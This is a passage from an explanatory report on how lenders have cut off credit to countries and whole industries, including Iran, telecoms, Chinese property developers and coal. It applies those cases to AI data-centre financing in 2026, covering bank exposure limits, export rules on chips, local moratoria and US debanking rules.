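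Other lenders were paid. A mostly Japanese group moved its payments from New York to London and received its money about a week late, so bankers outside the United States suspected Chase of acting for political reasons. Its chairman, David Rockefeller, was a friend of the Shah, whom Iran's revolution had overthrown.

But Chase also had a financial reason to hurry. American banks were keeping Iranian deposits to cover their loans to Iran, and a bank can normally do this only if the loan is already due. Declaring a default made the loan due immediately. It could also make Iran's other debts due, since many loan agreements let lenders demand repayment if the borrower defaults elsewhere. Field and Adam conclude that the American banks wanted both to punish Iran and to protect their shareholders.

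Iran released the hostages in January 1981 as part of a wider settlement, not in response to the default. The settlement unfroze Iran's assets, and about $3.7 billion of that money went to repay its syndicated bank loans. The United States and its banks had leverage over Iran because they held its savings, not because it needed to borrow.

| Case | Who held the power | What fell due | Other money | What the borrower gave up |
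|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Africa, 1985 | The banks until the freeze, then mostly the government | Short-term loans of $12 billion to $14 billion | Trade credit and small private loans | Economic growth, and a few reforms |
| Britain, 1956 | The US government | No large loan, but dollar reserves were running out | None on the scale needed | Its occupation of the canal zone |
| Iran, 1979 | The US government and the banks that held Iran's deposits | $4 million of interest, then the whole $500 million loan | Oil income and deposits elsewhere | The hostages and part of its frozen money, in 1981 |

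### What carries over to AI companies?

Like South Africa in 1985, an AI company is most exposed when it has financed something long-lasting with loans that fall due soon. Core Scientific is in this position because it has to repay its bridge loan by November 2027. Related Digital is not, because its bonds for the Michigan campus run until 2045. The amount a company has to refinance in the next year or so is therefore a better guide to its lenders' power than its total debt.

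Herd behaviour is also a risk in AI lending, but more for some lenders than for others. The banks lending to South Africa all depended on the same small pool of dollars for repayment, so each had reason to withdraw before the others did. CoreWeave's unsecured bondholders are in a similar position. A lender with a claim on particular chips and on Meta's payments for them has less to fear from other lenders leaving.

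That kind of collateral is one of the biggest differences between companies and countries. A data centre's lenders can take over the building and find another tenant, while South Africa's creditors had little chance of seizing a power station. A company also can't freeze its debts by decree. It can file for bankruptcy, which in the United States stops creditors from collecting while a court decides who gets what, but its owners may lose the company. A richer rival might also buy the company before it goes bankrupt, and in either case the computers would probably keep running.

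A company that cannot borrow may have to find the money by growing more slowly, as South Africa did. Slower growth did not bring the political change that South Africa's critics wanted. But it would satisfy someone who wanted AI companies to expand less quickly, even if the lenders had made no demands and cared only about being repaid.

Cutting off funding works only if the company can't get the money elsewhere. Britain gave way within weeks because a single government could block its access to the dollars it needed. South Africa could still find banks in Zurich and Frankfurt willing to lend. An AI developer has far more willing lenders than South Africa had, and can turn to insurers, chip suppliers and cloud companies.

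## What happened when lenders cut off whole industries?

Lenders have sometimes withdrawn from a whole industry. American telecoms companies lost their funding around 2001 because investors expected to lose money. Chinese property developers lost theirs after 2020, when the state limited how much they could borrow. Coal companies have lost funding more slowly since about 2015, as one bank after another adopted its own policy against lending to them. Telecoms and Chinese property collapsed within a few years, while world coal production kept growing.

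### American telecoms: fear of losses

*Boom and Bust in Telecommunications* (Couper, Hejkal and Wolman, 2003) dates the start of the boom to 1997 and the start of the bust to 2000. A 1996 law had let companies compete with the old local telephone monopolies, and the internet seemed likely to bring them endless traffic. Forecasts of that traffic were badly wrong.

The new companies often built duplicate networks in the same places. A consultant in Washington told Gerena, writing for the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond, that each company was laying fibre-optic cable next to cable that another had laid the month before. The city's mayor eventually suspended the digging because it disrupted traffic. Any one of these networks might have paid for itself if no other company had built one there. Employment in the industry grew by 36% between January 1996 and March 2001 (Carbone, 2006, *Cutting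 the cord*).

According to InternetNews' *Railroad Shakeout A Precedent For Telecom Companies?*, telecoms companies owed about $650 billion as the failures began to spread. They had borrowed much of it from banks and bondholders, but also from the manufacturers of their equipment. Peterson's *Vendor finance* calls these manufacturers some of the biggest and most reckless lenders of the boom.

When a supplier lends to a customer, both companies can look healthier than they are. Suppose a new phone company has no cash, and a manufacturer lends it $100 million to buy equipment that cost the manufacturer $60 million to make. The manufacturer reports $100 million of sales and $40 million of profit but has received no money. If the customer fails before repaying anything, the manufacturer has lost the $60 million and is left with only used equipment. Nortel, a Canadian manufacturer, had extended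 $150 million of credit to NETtel. After NETtel went bankrupt, the highest bid for its assets was $21.4 million, according to eWeek's *Vendor Financing Backfires*.

Lucent, the world's largest telecom equipment maker, went furthest in financing its customers. By March 2000 it had committed $7.2 billion, about 19% of its previous year's sales, the magazine CFO reported. InternetNews' *Lucent Still Sees Light At End Of Tunnel* puts the eventual total at $8.1 billion. Broadcom takes a similar risk today with its backstop for Anthropic's chips.

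Lucent then ran short of money itself. Its shares lost about 77% of their value in 2000, and in February 2001 it had to arrange $6.5 billion of new financing, partly to keep its credit rating from falling to junk (Los Angeles Times' *Lucent Secures $6.5 Billion in New Financing*). Two months later it declared one of its biggest borrowers, the internet provider Winstar, in default. Winstar had borrowed about $700 million from Lucent and had missed about $75 million of interest payments. It filed for bankruptcy within days and sued Lucent for $10 billion, accusing it of breaking their financing agreement, the Los Angeles Times (2001) reported. Winstar was already failing, so Lucent's decision probably affected when it went bankrupt more than whether it did. A court later ordered Lucent to return $188 million it had collected from Winstar shortly before the bankruptcy.

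Lucent's loans had also hidden how weak demand was. The SEC, the American securities regulator, accused Lucent of a $1.1 billion accounting fraud that included a $125 million software sale to Winstar. Investors who used Lucent's sales figures to judge the industry were therefore partly counting purchases that Lucent's own loans had paid for.

Hundreds of telecoms companies failed, according to PBS's *Boom and Bust*. Global Crossing went bankrupt in January 2002, and WorldCom, which had falsified its accounts, followed in July. *Get Ahead of AI's Latest Bottleneck* (Fry, 2026), an investment newsletter article, says that the two companies' bondholders recovered just over 20 cents on the dollar, but gives no source. The industry's capital spending roughly halved within about three years. Lucent's revenue fell from $38.3 billion in 1999 to $8.8 billion in 2006, and its staff from 153,000 to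 29,800, according to Lazonick and March's *The Rise and Demise of Lucent Technologies*. Part of that fall came from Lucent spinning off two large divisions, but most of the phone companies it had hoped to supply no longer existed.

Lenders had stopped new construction for years, but the fibre they had already financed stayed in the ground and became cheaper to use. In 2003 a Singaporean company paid $250 million for 61.5% of Global Crossing, which had listed more than $22 billion of assets when it went bankrupt. Better equipment at each end of a cable also let each strand of fibre carry far more data. In the years that followed, Google and other internet companies bought or leased unused fibre cheaply, and low bandwidth prices helped make online video affordable.

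### Chinese property: a limit set by the state

On 20 August 2020, China's central bank and housing ministry told large developers at a meeting in Beijing about new limits on their debt. Twelve companies, including Evergrande, Sunac and Country Garden, would try the rules first, according to Caixin Global's *Developers Face New Debt Limits as Property Crackdown Continues* (2020). Officials worried about a price bubble and developers' debt. Some analysts thought officials also wanted banks to lend more to manufacturers and high-tech companies. The government published no official text (Caixin Global, *Regulators' Three Red Lines on Debt Spur Property Developers to Curb Leverage*, 2020), so outsiders learned the details from leaks and attendees.

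State media called the tests the "three red lines". The table applies them to an invented developer with 200 billion yuan of assets and 170 billion of liabilities. The liabilities include 50 billion that buyers have paid in advance for unfinished flats, which the first test subtracts from both assets and liabilities. The developer has 60 billion yuan of debt, 20 billion of it due within a year, and 12 billion in cash.

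| Test | Limit | The invented developer | Sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liabilities divided by assets, without buyers' advance payments | No more than 70% | 120 ÷ 150 = 80% | Caixin Global |
| Debt minus cash, divided by equity | Under 100% | 48 ÷ 30 = 160% | Caixin Global |
| Cash divided by short-term debt | At least 1 | 12 ÷ 20 = 0.6 | Caixin Global |

A developer that passed every test could increase its debt by 15% a year. Each failure lowered that limit by five percentage points, so a developer that failed all three could not increase its debt at all, according to finews.asia's *Top Chinese Developers Breach Beijing's «Red Lines» on Debt*. S&P Global China Ratings (2020) gives 5% for one failure and 10% for two, which is probably a slip, since it would reward a developer for failing a second test. Even the 15% limit was a constraint, because more than 40% of the 87 developers that S&P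 followed had increased their debt by more than that in the first half of 2020 from a year earlier.

To pass the first test, the invented developer would have to sell 50 billion yuan of assets, a quarter of everything it owned, and use the money to pay down what it owed. That would bring the ratio to 70 ÷ 100. One company might manage this, but many were trying to sell land and flats at the same time. In January 2021 the government extended the rules to all developers. By June, 14 of the 30 largest still failed at least one test, according to Estates Gazette's *Half of China's developers fall foul of Beijing's three red lines*.

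*China's property developers seek to dodge new rules* describes how some developers moved borrowing off their balance sheets instead of reducing it. It puts Evergrande's borrowings in 2020 at 835.5 billion yuan, or $124 billion. Evergrande's accounts for June 2021 showed only about 570 billion yuan, but its total liabilities were still close to 2 trillion yuan because it owed large sums to suppliers, builders and home buyers. A limit on reported debt might similarly push AI companies to use more leases and special purpose vehicles.

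Evergrande said in September 2021 that it was in unprecedented difficulty. It missed bond payments, rating agencies declared it in default that December, and a Hong Kong court ordered its liquidation in January 2024. Its shares fell from more than HK$25 in 2020 to a few cents, according to CUHK Business School.

The red lines only partly explain the collapse. *China's Real Estate Problem*, from the Chinese business school CKGSB, says they triggered an industry-wide cash shortage but blames Evergrande's own management for much of its trouble. finews.asia counted Evergrande as failing two tests, which would still have let it add about 42 billion yuan of debt a year. The rules also did not stop banks from renewing old loans, but they gave lenders and home buyers a simple way to see which developers were weak. According to *Volatility Spillovers in China's Real Estate Crisis* (2026), leaked documents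 showed how badly companies had failed the tests, and after January 2021 any hint of trouble made a developer's shares fall sharply. Banks and developers had expected the government to back down, so many were unprepared when it didn't.

Chinese developers began building about 2.24 billion square metres of floor space in 2020 and about 740 million in 2024, a fall of two-thirds, according to official statistics. BloombergQuint's *What China's Three Red Lines Mean for Property Firms* reports that property had accounted for about a quarter of the economy. Economic growth dropped to 3% in 2022, though pandemic lockdowns also contributed. Many families had paid for flats that developers stopped building, and in the summer of 2022 buyers at hundreds of sites threatened to stop paying their mortgages. Local governments lost much of their income from land sales.

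Regulators began to relax the rules once developers started failing, and in late 2022 they encouraged banks to extend developers' loans. Construction kept falling because the shortage of credit had already scared buyers away, and developers had little use for loans without buyers.

### Coal: policies adopted by banks

Most of the banks that left coal did so under their own policies, without being ordered to, after campaigners, investors and some regulators pressed them to reduce carbon emissions. The best evidence on what followed comes from *Measurement and Effects of Bank Exit Policies* (Green and Vallee, 2024), which identified 82 banks with coal policies, including many of the largest banks. Banks that adopted policies had previously provided 60% of the coal industry's debt.

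The policies differ so much that counting them would mean little. The Japanese bank MUFG said only that from 2020 it would not finance new coal power plants or mines that remove mountaintops. In 2019, Barclays stopped financing new mines for thermal coal, the kind power stations burn, and new coal plants and expansions. It also stopped general lending to companies that earn more than half their revenue from thermal coal, a threshold that falls to 30% in 2025 and 10% in 2030. Green and Vallee listed the kinds of coal finance a bank might provide and scored each policy by the share it ruled out, which was 0.93 for Barclays and 0.14 for MUFG.

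They then calculated how exposed each coal company was to these policies:

E = w₁S₁ + w₂S₂ + …

w is the share of the company's financing that came from each bank between 2009 and 2013, and S is the strength of that bank's policy in a given year. A company that had raised half its money through Barclays and half through MUFG would score about 0.54, while one that had raised 10% through Barclays and 90% through MUFG would score 0.22. The shares date from before the policies, so a company could not lower its score by switching banks later.

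This comparison helps separate the effect of the banks' decisions from the decline of coal itself. Cheap gas or a carbon tax would affect two similar miners in the same country about equally, whichever banks they used. If the miner with the stricter banks borrows less, the banks' policies are a likely reason. The study covers loans and bonds from 2005 to 2021 for 486 companies that produce about three-quarters of the world's coal.

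A one-standard-deviation increase in exposure reduced a company's new borrowing by about 20% a year. Small companies, miners and companies that did little besides coal lost the most. Exposure mainly affected whether a company borrowed in a given year, not how much it borrowed when it did. Lenders seem to have refused credit to some companies rather than made smaller loans to everyone.

Power plants also closed sooner. After 2015, the same increase in exposure made a plant 41% more likely to retire in any year. For example, a plant with a 2% yearly chance of closing would instead have a chance of about 2.8%. In their January 2024 draft, Green and Vallee estimated that the policies had prevented a billion tonnes of emissions. The published version of *Measurement and Effects of Bank Exit Policies* lowers the estimate to 620 million tonnes.

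### Did other lenders fill the gap?

Green and Vallee found no clear sign that coal companies replaced the lost money by finding new banks or selling shares. Exposed companies also had less long-term debt on their balance sheets, so they are unlikely to have replaced it by borrowing from lenders missing from the loan records. But the records end in 2021, and private credit has grown substantially since.

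In 2020 the finance chief of Whitehaven Coal, an Australian miner, said that its banks supported it well, but by 2023 he was saying that a coal producer found it increasingly hard to attract outside money. A year later Whitehaven borrowed $1.1 billion from 17 private lenders and one bank, according to Alternative Credit Investor's *Private credit firms tap fossil fuel market* (2024). It paid 6.5 percentage points above the benchmark rate, which added $71.5 million a year in interest. The Star's *Banks shying away from fossil fuels bolster private credits* (2024) reports that the banks' retreat most affects medium-sized fossil fuel companies with few other businesses. Private lenders disclose less than banks do, so campaigners may find them harder to track.

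Other studies have found much weaker effects. Haushalter, Henry and Iliev (2023), in *Can Banks Save Mountains?*, studied policies against mountaintop mining at the 80 largest lenders to coal companies. On average, the policies changed neither the lending nor the mining. Large banks and banks under public scrutiny did cut their loans, and the results fit the view that banks announced the policies under pressure to look greener. Green and Vallee explain the difference by saying that banks broke their narrow mountaintop policies but mostly kept to the broader ones. In Germany, Sondershaus (2024), in *Banking on Coal, Still*, found that banks did not reduce their funding of coal after the government decided in 2020 to phase it out.

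Total bank financing for fossil fuels hardly changed. *The challenge of phasing-out fossil fuel finance in the banking sector* (Rickman, Falkenberg and colleagues, 2024) reports $592 billion of bank loans and bonds in 2021, against a yearly average of $584 billion between 2010 and 2016. Four large European banks had cut their lending by more than 40%, while several Canadian and Japanese banks had raised theirs by more than a quarter. In Australia, Chinese and Japanese banks replaced Australian banks that withdrew from coal loans. The totals include oil and gas, so coal companies could have lost financing even though the sector as a whole did not.

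Rickman and colleagues also modeled what happens as banks leave fossil-fuel lending one at a time. When a bank leaves, the remaining banks try to replace its share of the loans they made together. Even if regulators cap how fast each bank may increase its fossil-fuel lending, the early departures have almost no effect. Loans begin to fail once the remaining banks reach their caps and can no longer replace the lost lending.

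At that point, one bank's refusal can block much more money than that bank would have lent. If ten banks share a $1 billion loan equally and one leaves without being replaced, the other nine lend nothing either, so the borrower loses the full $1 billion because one bank withheld $100 million. In the model, an incomplete loan fails altogether, but a real borrower might accept a smaller loan or build something smaller.

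### The Carmichael mine

Adani, an Indian conglomerate, built a smaller version of the Carmichael coal mine it had planned in Queensland, Australia. The original project would have produced up to 60 million tonnes a year and included a new railway, for about A$16.5 billion. Environmental groups lobbied possible lenders one by one. Dozens of banks refused or said they had no plans to lend, including Australia's four largest. Westpac's 2017 policy limited new thermal-coal lending to regions that already had mines, which excluded Carmichael's. Two big Chinese banks did not lend either, and Queensland's government vetoed a federal loan of about A$900 million for the railway.

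In November 2018 Adani said it would pay for the mine with its own money. The new plan cost about A$2 billion and used an existing railway for part of the route. The mine would start by producing 10 to 15 million tonnes a year and could grow to 27.5 million. Adani exported its first coal from the mine at the end of 2021, years later than it had hoped.

The banks' refusal to lend only partly explains why the mine was smaller. Coal prices had fallen sharply by the middle of the decade, court cases had taken years, and Adani did not receive its last important environmental approvals until 2019. A mine that looked more profitable might have found a lender somewhere. But without outside money Adani had to choose a size it could afford, and even the largest version of the new plan was less than half the size of the original. "Self-funded" is also a loose description, because a group that owns ports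 and power stations can borrow against them and spend its own cash on a mine.

### Why some industries found other money

| Industry | How fast credit fell | How deep the effect was | Where borrowers turned | Side effects | Sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| American telecoms | Failures spread within about a year | Capital spending roughly halved | Equipment makers, until they ran short too | Lost jobs, a weakened supplier, cheap fibre | InternetNews; Lazonick and March |
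| Chinese property | Evergrande was in trouble after 13 months | Construction starts fell by two-thirds in four years | Suppliers and off-balance-sheet debt | Unfinished homes, slower economic growth | CKGSB; *China's property developers seek to dodge new rules* |
| Coal | Gradually, from about 2015 | About 20% less new borrowing for more exposed companies | Private credit and, in some cases, foreign banks | Costlier loans that outsiders can't easily see | Green and Vallee; The Star; Rickman and colleagues |

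The lenders' reasons for refusing largely explain how easily a borrower could replace them. When one bank expected a telecoms company to fail, other lenders had the same reason to refuse, and a higher interest rate would not have reassured them. When a bank leaves coal because of its own policy, other lenders have no such reason to refuse, and they may even benefit because a borrower with fewer choices will pay more. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Challenge of Credit Substitution* (2026) describes North American and Japanese banks expanding as European banks retreated from fossil fuels.

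A government rule can bind every lender in the country, whatever they think of the borrower, but developers will look for funding it doesn't cover. The effect of a cutoff also depends on how many lenders take part. Green and Vallee cite a study of Operation Choke Point, a US government campaign that pressed some banks to drop certain businesses. Those businesses fully replaced their loans because few banks took part.

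The most effective withdrawals also did the most harm to people who had no part in the borrowing. Chinese families lost their savings, and telecoms workers lost their jobs. The coal policies had milder side effects, partly because they changed much less. Barclays' timetable ran to 2030, which gave its clients years to adjust and other lenders years to take the bank's place.

### How AI computing differs

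AI chips lose value much faster than fibre. Two years without a customer would waste 40% of the life of a chip that is useful for five years, but 8% of the life of a cable that lasts 25. A company that bought a failed neocloud's chips cheaply in 2028 could use them for only a few years. The building and power connection last longer, but by Cleary Gottlieb's figures they make up only about two-fifths of a complete site's cost.

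If chips last five years, owners have to replace about a fifth of them every year just to keep the same number, though newer chips do more work. Companies that borrow to buy chips will therefore need lenders repeatedly, and a long credit freeze could shrink the amount of working AI hardware, which the telecoms bust did not do to fibre. Long loans for AI sites have the opposite problem of lasting too long. *Credit fuels the AI boom — and fears of a bubble* (Joshua and Fishlow, 2025) quotes Ruth Yang of S&P Global Ratings, who pointed out that data-centre deals can run for 20 to 30 years although nobody knows what the technology will look like in five.

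Demand is different too, at least for now. Most of the fibre laid in the boom carried no traffic when the lenders left, but in late 2026 CoreWeave was renting out older chips at higher prices than in their original contracts. As long as that lasts, a lender who refuses a good project leaves the profit to someone else, as happened with coal. If customers stopped paying for AI, all lenders would have the same reason to stop lending at once, as they did in telecoms.

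AI's largest builders also have much more cash than the telecoms start-ups did. Like Adani, they could build a version of their plans without lenders, though it would be much smaller. At their 2026 rate, the four biggest hyperscalers' operations generate less than half the cash that JPMorgan expects the whole industry to spend on AI in 2027.

Established phone companies survived the telecoms bust, and Verizon bought what was left of WorldCom in 2006. Like the telecoms start-ups, neoclouds have borrowed heavily to build before earning a profit. Hyperscalers could likewise buy the ones that fail.

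Bank policies like those on coal would probably be too slow to affect the data centres now under construction. Microsoft expects to open its first building at Abilene little more than a year after taking over the project. If a bank gave its AI clients as long to adjust as Barclays gave coal companies, they would replace their chips at least once before the bank stopped lending to them.

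## Do lenders act on politics or on risk?

Banks that stopped lending to coal companies usually published a policy about it. The banks that turned down or sold AI loans in 2026 mostly stayed anonymous, and people who spoke to reporters about them often gave several reasons at once. A lender's reason determines what would bring it back.

A lender might refuse a loan because it expects to lose money or has already lent as much as its limits allow. It might also fear that an election or a new law will stop the borrower from repaying, or it might disapprove of what the borrower does.

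### What each motive predicts

| Motive | When the lender refuses | Would a higher interest rate help? | Who is refused | Would a guarantee help? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected loss | After bad news about the borrower or its customers | Yes, up to a point | The weakest borrowers first | Yes, if the guarantor is sound |
| Full loan book | As loans pile up, often near the end of the year | Not much | Anyone tied to a company the bank has lent a lot to, even a strong one | Only if the bank has room for more of the guarantor's risk |
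| Political event | Soon after an election, a vote or a new rule | Sometimes, but not if the loan might be illegal | Borrowers in the affected place or with the affected customers | It may cover missed payments but can't make a loan legal |
| Disapproval | After protests or a change in the bank's own policy | No | Every borrower in the disfavoured business | No |

A bank with no room for more loans can look from outside like one that objects to AI, because both refuse to lend even at a higher interest rate. But the full bank will lend again once it has sold some loans, and it may gladly arrange a loan for others to hold. A bank that objects to AI has no reason to do either. A bank may also act on both politics and risk, as Chase probably did when it left South Africa in 1985.

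### Did the midterm elections cause the pullback?

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026, and some investors expected tighter limits on data centres. The Democratic governor-elect of Texas, where many developers are building, had called for an immediate halt to new data centres, according to newmoney's *ΙNG*, a Greek account of Bloomberg's reporting. Jay Bala, who runs the investment firm AIP, told Reuters that most banks and credit investors would "take a wait and see approach" after the election.

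But the banks had begun to retreat long before the vote. Several had reached their internal limits by the spring, and their loan sales had been under way for months, as Omni reported. Most of the rise in CoreWeave's bond yields also came before election day.

Loan prices did not track political opposition either. After the election, the loan for the New Mexico site, which did not have enough power, was expected to sell at a bigger discount than the Texas and Wisconsin loans, even though Texas's governor-elect wanted to halt new projects. This is only a rough test, because the halt might have spared a campus already under construction.

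The election may still have made nervous investors more nervous. The Nasdaq 100 fell sharply two days after the vote, and the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網, summarising the Financial Times, reports that the result deepened fears of stricter regulation. But any new federal law was some way off, because the new Congress would not sit until January and the president could veto its bills.

### Full loan books and weak borrowers

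The concentration of bank lending in data centres explains the loan sales better than the election does. Reuters reported that JPMorgan's loans in the property category that includes data centres had grown to $29 billion by the end of September. That was 12% of the bank's commercial property loans, up from 8% three years earlier. The category also includes other kinds of buildings, and the bank doesn't publish its lending limit, so we can't tell from these figures how close it was to reaching that limit.

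Some banks are reluctant to lend even with guarantees from Anthropic or Google, and several withdrew from the $63 billion Anthropic deal. This also suggests that banks have reached their exposure limits. A guarantee from Google does little for a bank that is already at its limit on exposure to Google.

David Lucking, a structured-finance partner at the law firm Linklaters, said banks had to find ways to keep lending within their capital and risk limits, 聯合新聞網 reported. More deals were using a format called 144A, which lets lenders resell the debt to a wide range of large investors. Banks that disapproved of AI would not have looked for ways to keep lending.

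Two of Reuters' sources said the change in attitude took only a few days, which is faster than a loan book normally fills up. The fall in the market may explain the speed. Suppose a bank with a limit of $6 billion already holds $4 billion of loans and is arranging another $5 billion, of which it expects to sell all but $1 billion. If the buyers disappear, the bank would hold $9 billion instead of $5 billion, putting it over its limit even though it has promised no new loans.

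The interest rates investors demanded fit expected losses better than they fit politics. Rates rose much more for neoclouds than for the big cloud companies. Bank of America's Yuri Seliger calculated that the spread on ten-year hyperscaler bonds had widened by about 0.5 percentage points in 2026 by early November, against 0.2 points for strong industrial companies with no tie to AI. So spreads widened more even for the richest AI builders than for similar companies in other industries, but only by about 0.3 points.

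CoreWeave's bonds and loans make a good comparison because they have the same borrower. On 25 November, one of its unsecured bonds yielded 18% while its delayed-draw loans traded at around face value, according to The Business Times. Investors who disapproved of CoreWeave would have wanted to sell both. The loans were worth more because chips and customer contracts backed them. Fear of political restrictions is harder to rule out as an explanation, since a ban on new data centres would do less damage to loans for chips that are already earning money.

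### Local opposition and moratoria

Even a bank that is indifferent to a protest's cause can worry that the protest will delay a project. *How banks are navigating the AI data center backlash* (Crosman, 2026) reported at the end of August that community opposition was making the biggest lenders, including JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs and Bank of America, rethink how they managed risk, but was not slowing them down.

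Lenders nearly faced a larger political risk in Maine, where the legislature passed LD 307 in the spring. The bill would have imposed a moratorium on data centres of 20 megawatts or more until 1 November 2027. Governor Janet Mills vetoed it on 24 April, The Decoder reported, because it would have blocked a $550 million project at a former paper mill in the town of Jay. She expected the project to create more than 800 construction jobs and at least 100 permanent ones. The legislature did not override her veto, but she set up a council to recommend policies for large data centres by January 2027. Lenders in Maine therefore had to consider what the state might do next, even after the bill failed.

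The size of this risk depends on whether a moratorium delays a project or cancels it. The $10 billion project in the earlier example borrows $8.5 billion over ten years at 6%. If a moratorium kept it closed for a year and nobody paid the interest, the lender would lose about $510 million. If the chance of that were 10%, the expected loss would be $51 million, which the lender could recover by raising the interest rate by about 0.13 percentage points.

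Spreads on data-centre projects typically rose by 1.18 points in the three months to early December. Fear of delay explains little of this increase, since lenders would have had to think a one-year delay more than 90% likely for it to explain the whole rise. Fear of abandoned projects could explain much more. An 11% chance of a ban that left the site half-built and cost lenders half their money would be enough to explain the whole rise.

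A moratorium might help a borrower that owns a finished data centre, because fewer competitors could open nearby. Companies with large unfinished projects have more to lose, and analysts at Baird named Oracle and CoreWeave among those that delays or moratoria could affect.

### Loans for Chinese users of American chips

Political events had a much clearer effect on lending in Asia. Since 2022 the United States has stopped Chinese companies from buying the most advanced American chips, but those companies could still legally rent the chips in data centres abroad. According to The Business Times' *‘Data centre financing may hit the brakes’*, Asia-Pacific data-centre companies have borrowed about $49 billion since 2023, often against contracts with customers, many of whom were Chinese.

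In January 2026, at least nine bankers at global lenders were already privately worried that their banks might face more American scrutiny over loans involving chips, according to The Star's *Bankers fear US scrutiny of loans involving chips*. A Western bank had declined to finance a Malaysian data-centre operator late in 2025 because of the operator's links to China. JPMorgan had worked for months on a loan of about $300 million to PaleBlueDot AI, an American neocloud, for chips in Japan that the Chinese social media company Xiaohongshu would use.

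These bankers worried as much about harm to their own institutions as about repayment. In 2025, Republican senators had accused the American venture capital firm Benchmark of aiding Beijing by investing in the Chinese start-up behind Manus, an AI product, and the US Treasury had sent the firm a letter about the deal. Still, other lenders went ahead. JPMorgan and Citigroup had each committed about $120 million to a $2.8 billion loan for Bridge Data Centres in Malaysia, which had ByteDance as a customer. PaleBlueDot also eventually got its loan, though for $255 million.

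The new American licence rule, announced on 16 November 2026, covered chip buyers in Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil. The next day, lenders across the region were trying to work out which loans it affected, according to The Straits Times' *Banks pause US$480 million chip loan tied to China’s ByteDance*. NDTV's *Billions In Data Centre Deals Grind To Halt After Chip Curbs*, which carried Bloomberg's reporting, names several of them.

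| Borrower | Chinese customer | Loan | What lenders did | Sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge Data Centres | ByteDance | $6.6 billion | Some delayed it to make further checks | NDTV |
| Aolani Cloud | ByteDance | $480 million | Paused it; five discussed pulling out or not joining | The Straits Times |
| Digital Halo | Alibaba | $372 million | One bank declined; others asked more questions | NDTV |
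| GMI Cloud | Tencent | $300 million | At least one fund declined | NDTV |
| PaleBlueDot AI | Xiaohongshu | $255 million | Had already made the loan; one sought legal advice | The Business Times |

The first four loans total about $7.8 billion. Faisal (2026), in *US Chip Curbs Freeze Billions in Asian Data Centre Loans*, found no report by late November that any had been cancelled, although some bankers privately described Aolani's loan as dead.

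This episode closely matches the predictions for a political event. Lenders reacted within a day, and the affected loans depended on some of China's largest technology companies, not on weak customers. Two weeks later, investors placed orders for more than twice the amount of CoreWeave's Meta-backed loan, although CoreWeave was in much worse financial shape than ByteDance. None of the reports mentions a lender offering to go ahead at a higher rate. The News International's *US chip curbs trigger bank scrutiny of Asia AI data centres* (2026) reported that by December lenders were increasingly asking borrowers to prove they had an export licence before releasing money for chips, which would not satisfy a bank that disapproved of Chinese customers.

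Before the new rule, lenders had also begun to write the political risk into loan agreements. They asked for large termination fees and bigger payments in advance. One proposed term would make GMI Cloud repay its whole loan early if the United States put Tencent on a restricted list. That term would help the lender only if GMI Cloud could find $300 million just as it lost Tencent as a customer.

Even a full reversal of the rule might not restore lending to its earlier level. S&P analysts wrote on 24 November that lenders would probably remain more cautious because they had seen how American policy could affect projects abroad.

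### The dispute over "debanking"

The Western bank declined the Malaysian deal in 2025 partly because it feared how Washington would react, even though Chinese companies could legally rent the chips at the time. The Trump administration has been trying to stop American banks from refusing other lawful customers for fear of criticism, a practice it calls debanking.

On 7 August 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14331, *Guaranteeing Fair Banking for All Americans* (Federal Register, 2025), in which he accused financial institutions of "unacceptable practices". The lawyers Berger, Huber and colleagues (2025) note that the order distinguishes refusals based on "material, measurable, and justifiable risks" from those based on beliefs or lawful business activities.

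Trump's executive order defines politicised or unlawful debanking broadly. The definition covers refusing a customer over political or religious beliefs, as well as refusing a loan or offering worse terms because the bank disfavours a lawful business for political reasons. The order told regulators to look for such practices and take remedial action, which could include fines, according to the Texas Bankers Association's *Trump signs executive order to curb de-banking practices*.

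The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, acted on the order that September. The OCC (2025) said banks should decide whom to serve through "individualized, objective, and risk-based analyses." In April 2026 the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), another bank regulator, issued a rule on reputation risk, the chance that public reaction to a customer harms a bank.

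The rule restricts regulators, not banks. The agencies may not criticise or punish a bank over reputation risk, or press it to drop a customer because they object politically to the customer's lawful business, according to OCC's *Agencies Issue Final Rule to Prohibit Use of Reputation Risk by Regulators* (2026). The rule took effect on 9 June, according to the Federal Register (2026). Regulators can still object to credit, liquidity, market and operational risks (Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor, 2026). So an examiner could warn a bank that it had lent too much to data centres, but not that its AI clients were unpopular.

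On 14 October 2026 the OCC published its report on nine large banks, including JPMorgan, Bank of America, Citibank and Wells Fargo. After reviewing nearly 100,000 complaints and about 420,000 pages of documents, it concluded that all nine had vague reputation-risk policies that disadvantaged some customers between 2020 and September 2025. National Law Review's *OCC Final Report on Debanking Focuses on Subjective Risk Practices* lists six kinds of business that banks had restricted, including coal, firearms, Arctic oil and gas, and digital assets. AI is not among them, but the OCC said its list was incomplete.

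In 2021, PNC denied a media company a line of credit after the bank's environmental and social governance group objected to one owner's speech and another's donations. In the bank's records, an employee wrote that it was "really difficult to justify aligning ourselves with" a company whose owners were known for opinions so contrary to PNC's values, according to Pathway's *Conservative, Christian groups were among those cited as ‘reputational risks’ by banks* (2026). The quoted explanation does not mention whether the company could repay.

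The coal cases are less clear. Jonathan Gould, who heads the OCC, said that banks had restricted coal lending because of headlines and protests, not financial risk (*OCC Comptroller Gould* (2026)). But falling coal prices had given lenders financial reasons to leave the industry. The OCC also found that exceptions to banks' policies may have preserved lucrative relationships while smaller companies lost services. Lucrative customers may therefore overcome lenders' disapproval more easily than the simple prediction suggests.

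JPMorgan replied that its policies prohibited political and religious discrimination, and that the report covered "a limited number of historical interactions." It blamed a culture of caution on years of second-guessing by regulators, according to Business Standard's *Nine large banks engaged in so-called debanking, says US regulator*. It also acknowledged failings at WePay, a payments business that had shut the accounts of merchants selling Trump-related goods and that JPMorgan has since closed. CBS News's *Top U.S. banks dropped customers over political and religious views, regulator says* reports that Citibank and Wells Fargo referred the network to a statement by the Bank Policy Institute, a trade group, which supported fair access and wanted supervisors to focus on material financial risk.

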